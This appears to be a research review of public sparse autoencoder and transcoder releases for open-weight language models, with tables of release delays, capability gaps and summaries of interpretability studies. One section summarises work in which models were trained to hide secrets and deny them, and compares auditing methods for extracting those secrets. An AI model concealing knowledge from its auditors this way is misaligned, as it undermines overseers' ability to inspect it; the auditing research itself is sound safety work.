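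Neuronpedia lists an SAE by David Chanin for Olmo 3 7B under May 2026, so the delay was at most 211 days. It probably belongs to Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, which covers layers 4, 16 and 28. For the 32B model, Neuronpedia has one SAE by Bartosz Cywinski, also under May 2026, with 131,000 latents at layer 32 of 64. Visitors to that page can't run new text through the model.

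A third set, on Hugging Face, covers the residual stream of the reasoning model Olmo 3 7B Think. The set's maker trained it on a sample of an older Dolma release plus instruction data, even though the newer corpus was public.

By May 2026 Ai2 had already updated the family with Olmo 3.1, announced on 12 December 2025, which improved reasoning and instruction following. But the Olmo 3 data has been useful for other models. Zhuo and colleagues trained their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Qwen3 8B on a 5:2:1 mixture of Olmo 3 pretraining text, chains of thought and instruction data.

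### Every case in one table

*60 Layers of Interpretability*, a post by Kruger on a personal blog, describes SAEs for all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B, with 43,008 latents each. Claude and GPT-4o independently labelled 50 latents per layer, or 3,000 in total, which is about one in 860. The post's date is unclear, so the delay for this set can't be calculated.

The table leaves out GPT-2, because its delay was mostly a wait for a method to be developed. It also leaves out dictionary releases that added little to an earlier one for the same model. The sign ≤ marks an upper bound. The last column gives any later version of the model, at any size, that its developer had already released when the dictionary came out.

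| Model | Weights public | Dictionary public | Delay (days) | Maker | Layers and sites | Newer version already out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18 Apr 2024 | by 9 Jul 2024 | ≤82 | EleutherAI | residual stream | no |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 Jun 2024 | 31 Jul 2024 | 34 | Google (developer) | all 42, three sites; 3 layers for chat version | no |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 Jun 2024 | 31 Jul 2024 | 34 | Google (developer) | 3 of 46, residual | no |
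| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 Jul 2024 | Jul or Aug 2024 | a few weeks | EleutherAI | 2 of 32, MLP | no |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 Jul 2024 | 27 Oct 2024 | about 96 | OpenMOSS | all 32, three sites and transcoders | Llama 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23 Jul 2024 | 10 Jan 2025 | 171 | Goodfire | 1 of 32, residual | Llama 3.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 Jul 2024 | 31 Jul 2024 | 0 | Google (developer) | all 26, three sites and transcoders | no |
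| Gemma 2 2B | 31 Jul 2024 | about 6 Aug 2025 | about 371 | circuit-tracer project | all 26, CLT | Gemma 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 Sep 2024 | by 26 Jan 2025 | ≤123 | EleutherAI | SAEs and transcoders | Llama 3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 Sep 2024 | by 29 May 2025 | ≤246 | circuit-tracer project | all 16, transcoders | Llama 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 Sep 2024 | about 6 Aug 2025 | about 315 | circuit-tracer project | all 16, CLT | Llama 4 |
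| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 6 Dec 2024 | 10 Jan 2025 | 35 | Goodfire | 1 of 80, residual | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | about 16 Apr 2025 | about 86 | Goodfire | 1 of 61 | no |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 20 Jan 2025 | by 26 Jan 2025 | ≤6 | EleutherAI | SAEs | no |
| R1 distilled, 8B | 20 Jan 2025 | Feb 2025 | ≤39 | OpenMOSS | SAEs | no |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 12 Mar 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 282 | Google (developer) | all, three sites and transcoders | no |
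| Qwen3 4B | 29 Apr 2025 | by 6 Aug 2025 | ≤99 | circuit-tracer project | all, transcoders | no |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 14B | 29 Apr 2025 | by 9 Nov 2025 | ≤194 | circuit-tracer project | all, transcoders | no |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B | 29 Apr 2025 | 30 Apr 2026 | 366 | Alibaba (developer) | all, residual | Qwen3.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29 Apr 2025 | by May 2026 | ≤397 | Adam Karvonen | 1 layer | Qwen3.5 |
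| Qwen3 8B | 29 Apr 2025 | 9 Nov 2026 | about 559 | ByteDance | all 36, CLT | Qwen3.5 and later |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 Aug 2025 | by 8 Aug 2025 | ≤3 | Goodfire | 1 layer | no |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 Aug 2025 | by 11 Sep 2025 | ≤37 | Andy Arditi | at least 4 layers, residual | no |
| Gemma 3 270M | 14 Aug 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 127 | Google (developer) | all 18, three sites and transcoders | no |
| Olmo 3 7B | Nov 2025 | by May 2026 | ≤211 | Decode Research | 3 layers, residual | Olmo 3.1 |
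| Olmo 3 32B | Nov 2025 | by May 2026 | ≤211 | Bartosz Cywinski | 1 of 64, residual | Olmo 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Feb or Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | ≤43 | Kroonen AI | 1 layer | no |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | from 16 Feb 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | ≤73 | Alibaba (developer) | all, residual | Qwen3.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2 Apr 2026 | by 16 May 2026 | ≤44 | rhizomatous | all 35, residual | no |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2 Apr 2026 | May 2026 | ≤59 | Decode Research | 3 layers, residual | no |
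| Gemma 4 31B | 2 Apr 2026 | by 6 Jun 2026 | ≤65 | David Chanin | 1 of 60, residual | no |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 Apr 2026 | unclear | unclear | Adam Kruger | all 60 | unclear |

He and colleagues made a similar comparison of five suites, but listed the coverage of all five as "Every Layer". These include Gemma Scope, which has three layers of Gemma 2 27B, and their own suite, which stops at layer 8 of Qwen3 8B. Their suite isn't in the table above because they had not released its weights when they described it in June 2026.

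### What the delays track

The table gives little evidence that developers are faster or slower than third parties. The median delay is 73 days over the seven developer rows and 91 days over the 24 dated third-party rows. But some rows contain several models, and counting each size separately reverses the order, with medians of 127 days for developers and 99 for third parties. The 15 developer-covered sizes also come from just three publication days, and most of the third-party delays are upper bounds.

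Coverage has a clearer relationship with delay. The median is about 160 days for releases that cover every layer, and 59 days for those known to cover only some. Three of the full releases are CLTs, a design that Anthropic published only in March 2025. Without them, the median for full coverage is 99 days. Part of the remaining difference is automatic, because a full suite includes a dictionary for each layer and so can't come before the model's first dictionary. The gap within one model is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first dictionary took a few weeks and the first full suite took about 96 days.

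Model size doesn't predict the delay for a first dictionary in this sample. Outsiders took at most 3 days for a 20B model, 35 days for a 70B model and about 86 days for a 671B model, but up to 211 days for Olmo 3 7B. Within a developer's release, size has almost no effect, since Google published its dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B and 27B on the same day. Size does limit coverage. The two models in the table above 35 billion parameters each have a dictionary for only one layer, both made by Goodfire.

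The last column depends as much on how often a developer releases models as on how long the dictionaries take. Gemma Scope 2 took 282 days and came out 104 days before Gemma 4. Qwen-Scope took at most 73 days for Qwen3.5, but Epoch AI dates the hosted Qwen 3.6 Plus to 31 March 2026, a month before the suite and only about six weeks after Qwen3.5. The same delay can therefore leave researchers with the newest model of one family and an outdated model of another.

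### Models that drop out of the average

Averages over this table understate the delay because a model is included only after somebody has made a dictionary for it. The problem is worst for large models. The earlier sections mention six open-weight models or families with more than 100 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4. Only R1 has a known dictionary, so the average delay for this group is R1's 86 days. By 7 October 2026, the other five had been out for between 166 and 806 days with no known dictionary.

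Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, keeps the unfinished cases in the count for as long as they were observed. If $n_i$ models are still waiting when $d_i$ of them get a dictionary, the estimated share still waiting after time $t$ is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

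For the large models, the only event is on day 86, when all six still lacked a dictionary and one got its first. The share without one falls to $1 - 1/6 \approx 83\%$ and stays there. Because it never reaches 50%, these data give no median delay for large models. Six cases are few, but most of these models have never had a dictionary.

### How far behind the open leaders the covered models were

Even a suite released on the same day as its model can cover a model far weaker than the best open-weight model then available. The next table therefore compares the largest model that each suite covers at every layer with the strongest open-weight model available when the suite came out.

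| Date | Suite | Largest model with every layer covered | Strongest open-weight model | Ratio of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Jul 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 405B | 44 |
| 27 Oct 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | 51 |
| 9 Nov 2025 | Qwen3 transcoders | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 235B-A22B, July version | 17 |
| 19 Dec 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 671 billion) | 25 |
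| 30 Apr 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Kimi K2.6 (about 1 trillion) | 29 |

The choice of Llama 3.1 405B as the leader for 2024 is a judgement. For the later dates, the leader is the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number. These three leaders scored 145.8, 146.5 and 151.6. The November 2025 choice was close, because Kimi K2 Thinking, released three days earlier, scored 145.6. If Kimi were the leader, that row's ratio would be about 70.

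DeepSeek-R1 is the main exception to the pattern. It was still among the strongest open-weight models when Goodfire published SAEs for it, but they covered only one layer. No release in the table combines a leading model with full coverage.

The ratios make the covered models look weaker than they are. Most of the leaders are mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3 235B-A22B, for example, uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, only 1.6 times as many as the dense 14B model. The 397B Qwen3.5 model scored 146.1 on the ECI, and the 35B-A3B scored 144.9 with one-eleventh as many parameters. The 35B-A3B also scored higher than two older, larger models, gpt-oss-120b (140.8) and the May 2025 version of R1 (142.2), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

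### From points to months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives one way to turn a score gap into time. It compares open models with closed ones, whose weights are private. For an open model released on date $D$, the gap is $D - T$, where $T$ is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. By this rule, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4 in the June 2026 data.

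By the same rule, the strongest model with a full suite from its developer was at least nine months behind the open leaders when the suite, Qwen-Scope, came out. That model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, scores 144.9. The version of Qwen3 235B-A22B released on 25 July 2025, 279 days before Qwen-Scope, scores 145.8.

The other way to estimate the lag is to divide the score gap by the rate of progress. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.7 points more than the 35B-A3B. Epoch AI finds that the best score of any model has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the lag about six months. But the best score among open models rose more slowly, from 145.8 to 151.6 in 269 days, or about 8 points a year. At that rate the lag is about ten months, close to the result of the date method.

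These figures are rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the 35B-A3B (141.0 to 151.4) and Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) overlap. The 35B-A3B's score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts for its customers, while the SAEs are for the base model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released six days before Qwen-Scope, may have been stronger than Kimi K2.6, which would make the gap larger.

The best fully covered model in Qwen-Scope was even further behind the closed leaders, by just over a year. On Epoch AI's list of record scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell just short of 144.9 in March 2025, and o3 passed it on 16 April. Most of that gap was between the covered model and the open leaders, because Epoch AI estimates that the open leaders have been only about four months behind the closed ones since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

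The gap also depends on the capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

### The distance in autumn 2026

In late September 2026 the leading open-weight models included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, published a new version of its Intelligence Index. Among models with released weights, GLM-5.3 and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied for first with 32 points. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 58. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its weights were not yet public.

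The newest models with a dictionary for every layer are much smaller than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. It is 16 times the size of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the largest model in a developer's suite, 18 times the size of Gemma 4 31B, and 20 times the size of Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B is probably the newest model with a dictionary for every layer, though an outsider trained those SAEs only on code.

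The leading open models reached the 35B-A3B's score in July 2025, so under the date rule it was at least 15 months behind them on 27 October. This distance grows by a day every day until someone releases SAEs or transcoders for a stronger model. Outsiders may already have shortened it with their SAEs for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, but Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B without an ECI score, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

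The Artificial Analysis scores can't be used for the same calculation, because the scale changes with each version. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on an earlier version in June, while its successor scores 32 on the new one. The new version widened the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 3 points to 12, even with Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as open. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the new score, so the gap may have widened because open models had benefited from seeing public test questions. Alternatively, the new tests may cover work at which open models are weaker. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Either way, a distance measured on public benchmarks is probably an underestimate for some uses.

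People's preferences show a smaller gap. The Arena website ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous replies. According to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the ranking for 16 to 22 November, the leader had 1,527 points, Kimi K3 had 1,488 and GLM-5.3 had 1,482. By the standard Elo formula, a lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the leader's reply to Kimi K3's about 56% of the time:

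$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56.$$

### How long researchers keep using covered models

Researchers often don't use the newest covered model anyway. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from November 2026, studies ten models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The newest is Qwen 2.5 7B, from September 2024. A lack of public dictionaries can't explain this choice, because Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs for the main experiments, on only 5 million tokens of text per model. They could have done the same with a 2026 model of the same size.

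Studies that need published transcoders have fewer models to choose from. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the corresponding models. One of their tests used eight of these transcoders, for Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2, models that all came out before September 2025. Another test used only neurons and needed no dictionary, so they could also include Gemma 4 26B A4B, released in April 2026.

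ByteDance's researchers chose Qwen3 8B for their new CLT, although the model was already 18 months old. Zhuo and colleagues don't explain the choice, but the model is small and has transcoders and SAEs that others can compare with the CLT.

Newer SAEs are easy to load. The SAELens library, which loads SAEs by name, handles the 2024 set for GPT-2 and the Olmo 3 SAEs in the same way, and Decode Research's *qwen3-30b-a3b-base* lists Qwen-Scope's SAEs for that model layer by layer. However, the 30B model takes more memory to run than Gemma 2 2B, and researchers can compare a new method with earlier results on the older models.

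These examples suggest that the release delay accounts for only a small part of the studied models' age, though they are only a handful of papers on dictionaries, and others surely use newer models. Llama Scope came out 96 days after Llama 3.1 8B, which is less than an eighth of the 831 days the model had been public by 1 November 2026. If OpenMOSS had published its suite on the day of the model's release, the papers of autumn 2026 would still have been about a model more than two years old.

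## What researchers found out with the suites

A second delay runs from the release of a dictionary's weights to the first explanation that somebody produced using the dictionary and tested by editing the model. Demonstrations released with the dictionary, such as Goodfire's and Alibaba's, don't count, because they would make the delay zero. For Gemma Scope, the delay was at most four months.

### Whether Gemma 2 recognises a name

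When asked about people or films they know nothing about, language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes refuse to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to look for what determines which response Gemma 2 2B and 9B give. The paper came out in November 2024, 93 to 122 days after the suite. Google DeepMind cites it as a use of Gemma Scope, along with work on models that keep secrets and on removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning.

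The team asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The team dropped the cases in between. It then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name, and scored each latent $j$ in layer $l$ by

$$s_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j},$$

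where $f$ is the share of known or unknown names on which the latent is active. The opposite difference finds latents for unknown names. To find a latent that works for every kind of name, the team took each latent's lowest score over the four kinds and chose the latent with the highest such minimum. A latent that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs therefore loses to one that scores 0.5 on everything.

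One of the two chosen latents, the known-name latent, is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". The other, the unknown-name latent, is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name latent was active more often and the known-name latent less often, as expected if these labels are right.

In the main test, the team asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name latent's direction to the activations, the model refused almost every time. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. When the team instead edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation, which is enough to disrupt a model in many ways, so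 the team also steered with ten random latents for comparison.

The study also explains part of the mechanism. Some attention heads in later layers attend to the name and retrieve facts about it, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. So a signal in the middle layers affects whether the later layers retrieve the facts.

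These effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B, which the team studied with Llama Scope. If the November version included the Llama results, Llama Scope's second delay was at most 34 days.

It is less clear that the SAEs were necessary. The search relied on names already labelled as known or unknown, and a researcher could use the same labels to train a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the activations) or subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes on name tokens tracked how well models could answer questions about the names. Their main text compares the latents only with random latents and random vectors. An advantage of the SAEs is that one latent, learned without labels, worked for all four kinds of name.

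In the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, one latent separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This result is only a correlation. In ordinary text, the latent is active on phrases about causes under investigation and undisclosed details.

### Getting a model to give up a secret

A safety researcher may want to find information that a model has learned but doesn't reveal, and asking for it often fails. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) tried four kinds of trick prompt on models trained to hide a word, and the word appeared in 0.5% to 4% of the answers.

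*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) extended this to three kinds of secret. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to hint at a word without saying it, and to answer as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it did. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. Because they had chosen the secrets, they could score any method for finding them. They gave a smaller model, the auditor, one exchange and the output of one method, and had it guess the secret.

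For the SAE method, the team picked latents by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the latent's average value on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is the share of all tokens on which it is active. A latent with an average value of 10 that is active on half of all tokens scores $10 \times \ln 2 \approx 6.9$. One with a value of 4 that is active on one token in a thousand scores about 27.6, so rare latents come first. The auditor got either written descriptions of the top latents or the tokens closest to their directions.

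Two simpler methods also interpret activations without a dictionary. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer to list likely next words. The other method lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the activation.

The last two methods need no access to activations. In one, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish. In the other, the model completes a user message, which its training to keep the secret may not cover. The table gives the results on prompts in which the user demanded the secret.

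| Extra information for the auditor | Hidden word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| tokens similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| prewritten start of the reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| completion of the user's message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

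The word and gender columns show percentages of correct guesses, and the instruction column shows a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses. SAE descriptions did much better on gender than the other methods that read activations, but did worse on the hidden instruction than listing similar tokens. Completing text did better than the SAEs on all three secrets.

Ordinary questions were a fairer test of the SAEs, because a model that refuses to answer may not activate its secret. When users asked for a hint, SAE tokens raised the auditor's success at guessing the secret word from 42.1% to 84.7%, about the same as the logit lens (84.0%) and similar tokens (85.1%). For identifying gender, SAE descriptions reached 85.4% and the logit lens 68.2%. SAE descriptions from the model before it was trained to keep the secret left the auditor at 50.0%, so the SAE was detecting something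 that training had added.

An earlier draft overstated how well the methods that read activations worked. The two Gemma models in that draft were trained almost entirely on the secrets, which left unusually strong traces in the activations. For the final version, Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat.

The study provides a working detector for one kind of secret. It doesn't explain how the model hides anything, and the team did not change any latents, so it doesn't mark the end of the delay being measured. It came out in October 2025, 14 to 15 months after Gemma Scope and about nine months after Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, but its best methods needed neither. Those methods require a service that lets the researcher write part of the model's side of the conversation, and they might fail on a model better trained to keep secrets.

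### Whether Qwen3 plans its next words

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, April 2026) studies planning in Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, using the choice between "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose the article before it writes the noun. The study used per-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues had published by November 2025, about five months earlier.

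Under a strict definition of planning, the model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also shape the words in between to fit. Decoding the later word from the activations isn't enough, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens without any plan.

On 458 prompts testing the choice between "a" and "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases improved steadily with model size from there, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right. In attribution graphs for the 14B model, latents for "accountant" fed into latents that promote "an".

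The two researchers tested this in three steps:

1. Where a model had answered correctly, they set the planning latents to zero. Performance on "an" cases fell.
2. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the planning latents by five. Performance on "an" cases improved a great deal, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random latents didn't help.
3. They repeated the edits with all other latents frozen. The effects were much weaker.

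The third step shows that most of the effect passes through the latents in between. This rules out the simpler explanation that the "accountant" direction resembles the direction for "an" and directly raises the probability of "an". The edits had almost no effect on "a" cases, probably because "a" is the model's default.

Rhyming couplets gave a more negative result. The models chose the rhyme early but mostly did not build the line towards it. The 14B model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, taking the sound from the first line when it was near the end of the second. When the researchers replaced the rhyme latents with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original line had.

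This study describes the most complete mechanism of the group and relied mainly on transcoders to find it. Hanna and Ameisen note that probes could replace the transcoders, but each task would need its own probe, and a probe would not show the intermediate "an" latents. They also mention recent work suggesting that ordinary neurons may be enough to trace circuits.

The researchers tested the 32B model's behaviour but not its internals, because the transcoders only cover models up to 14B. The experiments took only about one day on a single Nvidia H200 chip.

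### What starts a chain of thought

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, improves its arithmetic. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked whether intervening on a few latents could have the same effect. This University of Virginia team is separate from He, Wang and colleagues, who made the second Qwen3 suite.

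The Virginia team ran 1,000 school-level maths problems from GSM8K through each model twice, once asking for a direct answer and once asking for steps. It picked the latents whose average value at the first generated token differed most between the two prompts, tried steering with each, and kept the ones that helped. It then added them at the first token only, with a prompt that asked for a direct answer.

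| Model | SAEs from | Latents used | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | the team itself | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | the team itself | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
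| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma Scope 2 | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

Steering clearly works as a way to control the model. The steered 70B model also wrote only 53 tokens on average, compared with 268 after a step-by-step prompt. It is less clear what the latents are.

Steering changed the Llama 8B model's most likely opening from a number or dollar sign to "Let", as in "Let's". A model that has written "Let" tends to go on explaining, so the latent may only be changing the first word. If so, a researcher could start the model's response with "Let" instead of using the SAE. The main experiments don't include that comparison.

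They do include a comparison with a simpler kind of steering, which adds the average difference between the activations for the two prompts. On GSM8K, this method reached 68.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the SAE's 73.3%, but only 34.6% for Qwen3 4B and 16.2% for Gemma 3 4B. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that an SAE did something a simpler method could not. The comparison somewhat favored the SAE, though, because the team tried many latents and kept the successful ones, while for the simpler method they could tune only the strength of a single direction.

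The team also subtracted 25 of the latents from Qwen3 4B while it wrote step-by-step answers. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the answers stayed long. Without the same test on 25 random latents, the drop could be due to general damage to the model.

Two other results weaken the idea of a reasoning switch. Across 200 problems, the Llama 8B latent's activity had a correlation of only 0.14 with the type of prompt, and it did not differ between right and wrong answers. But the latent doesn't simply respond to the format, because a prompt that asked for phrases such as "First" and "Next" without any calculation activated it even less than a direct prompt did.

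A length limit may also have affected some of the comparisons with step-by-step prompting. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3 4B's step-by-step answers averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of 12, which suggests a 512-token cap that would have cut off most answers. A reasoning model that averaged 3,573 tokens on the same questions did gain from the step-by-step prompt. The Virginia team instead attributes the poor GPQA scores to the questions relying less on multi-step reasoning. If there was a cap, it could also have lowered the Qwen3 models' step-by-step scores on GSM8K, where answers averaged over 400 tokens.

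The paper first appeared in January 2026, at most 43 days after Gemma Scope 2. The team has revised it since, so the Gemma results could come from a later version. No public SAEs were available for Qwen3 at these two sizes, and the team trained its own with a library's default settings.

### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used Gemma Scope 2, about five months after its release, to measure how fine-tuning changed Gemma 3 1B. He fine-tuned the model separately on logic, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, and compared its activations before and after.

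Chopra measured how much fine-tuning changed the activations and latent values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the old and new activations never fell below 0.960, but for the latent values it fell as low as 0.557, in layer 22 after training on logic. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning has changed a great deal underneath activations that look stable.

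Thresholds could produce much of this gap without a real change in concepts. In the toy dictionary from the first section, a latent needs a value above 4.5 to be active. The activation $(4.4, 2.4)$ gives the first latent 4.4 and the third 4.56, so only the third is active. A small shift to $(4.55, 2.2)$ gives 4.55 and 4.49, so only the first is active. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their latent values have a similarity of 0. Adding random noise of the same size to the activations and measuring how much the latent values change would help separate this effect from a real change in concepts, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

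The paper claims that training on refusals changes early layers more than late ones, unlike the other three tasks. It bases this on a count of latents that switched on or off, 30 in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method first picks out unusual directions of change and then looks up ten latents for each, so the counts only reflect that it found three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. That difference, in a single small model, is weak evidence that safety training affects layers differently from other training.

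Chopra does not change the latents to measure the effect on the model's answers, so the results are correlations. The SAEs were useful for describing the changes in words, which isn't possible with raw activations. A language model sorted those descriptions into categories such as "code" and "reasoning". After the training on logic, four of the ten changed latents in layer 22 (40%) were in the "code" category.

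### How long the second delay was

The table gives the time from the dictionary to the study and from the model to the study. The figures are approximate because the papers' dates are known only to the month.

| Study | Model | Months since dictionary | Months since model | Result | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 3–4 | 3–4 | partial mechanism | not in the main text |
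| Cywiński and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 14–15 | 15–16 | detector | did better |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 10 | detector | did better |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | 5 | 12 | mechanism | suggested, not tested |
| He, Xiong and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B and 12B | under 2 | 10 | control | did worse (4B only) |
| He, Xiong and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 13 | control | not tested on this model |
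| Chopra | Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 14 | correlation | none |

Gemma Scope 2 came out 282 days after Gemma 3, and the first tested result followed 13 to 43 days later, 295 to 325 days after the model. The suite for Gemma 2 2B came out with the model, so the whole delay before the first tested result was research time. For most sizes of Qwen3, the wait for the suite was about as long as the wait from the suite to the first tested result.

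The people who made a dictionary often helped write the studies that used it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on Gemma Scope and on both studies of Gemma 2, and Hanna made the Qwen3 transcoders. Makers can start before the release and already know a dictionary's faults, so an outsider would probably have taken longer. The Virginia team and Chopra seem to be outsiders, but neither study describes a mechanism as detailed as those for names or for "a" and "an".

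### How much of the models' behaviour this covers

The findings are narrow. Each study picked a behaviour with a short, checkable outcome, such as a refusal or the choice between two grammatical articles, and then looked for matching latents. Ferrando and colleagues searched every layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 426,000 latents even with the suite's narrowest SAEs, and built their main experiments on two of them. They also excluded names the model only partly knew, where mistakes may be hardest for a reader to spot.

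Explaining one behaviour may not help much in explaining another. Hanna and Ameisen found no single circuit for planning in Qwen3, and think the models learn to plan separately for each kind of task. Even in the a/an prompts, most of the influence on the answer came through latents other than the planning ones. Their rule for finding rhyme latents also missed many. None of the studies estimates what share of a model's behaviour its findings explain.

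## Tests of whether the dictionaries describe the models

Each study in the previous section relied on a few latents, but a suite has millions. Makers of suites usually report scores such as FVU or how well a language model can explain the latents. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether good scores are evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts the model uses. Some scored dictionaries that could not have found such concepts, some retrained dictionaries to see whether the same latents reappeared, and others compared latents with simpler tools.

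### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so its SAE can't contain anything the model learned. They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
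- a copy with all the weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
- a copy like this that keeps the original token embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which each token gets a new random vector every time it appears.

A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE. It then judged, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens in a passage were the right ones. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. The test therefore became less informative as the models grew, although people most want to interpret large models.

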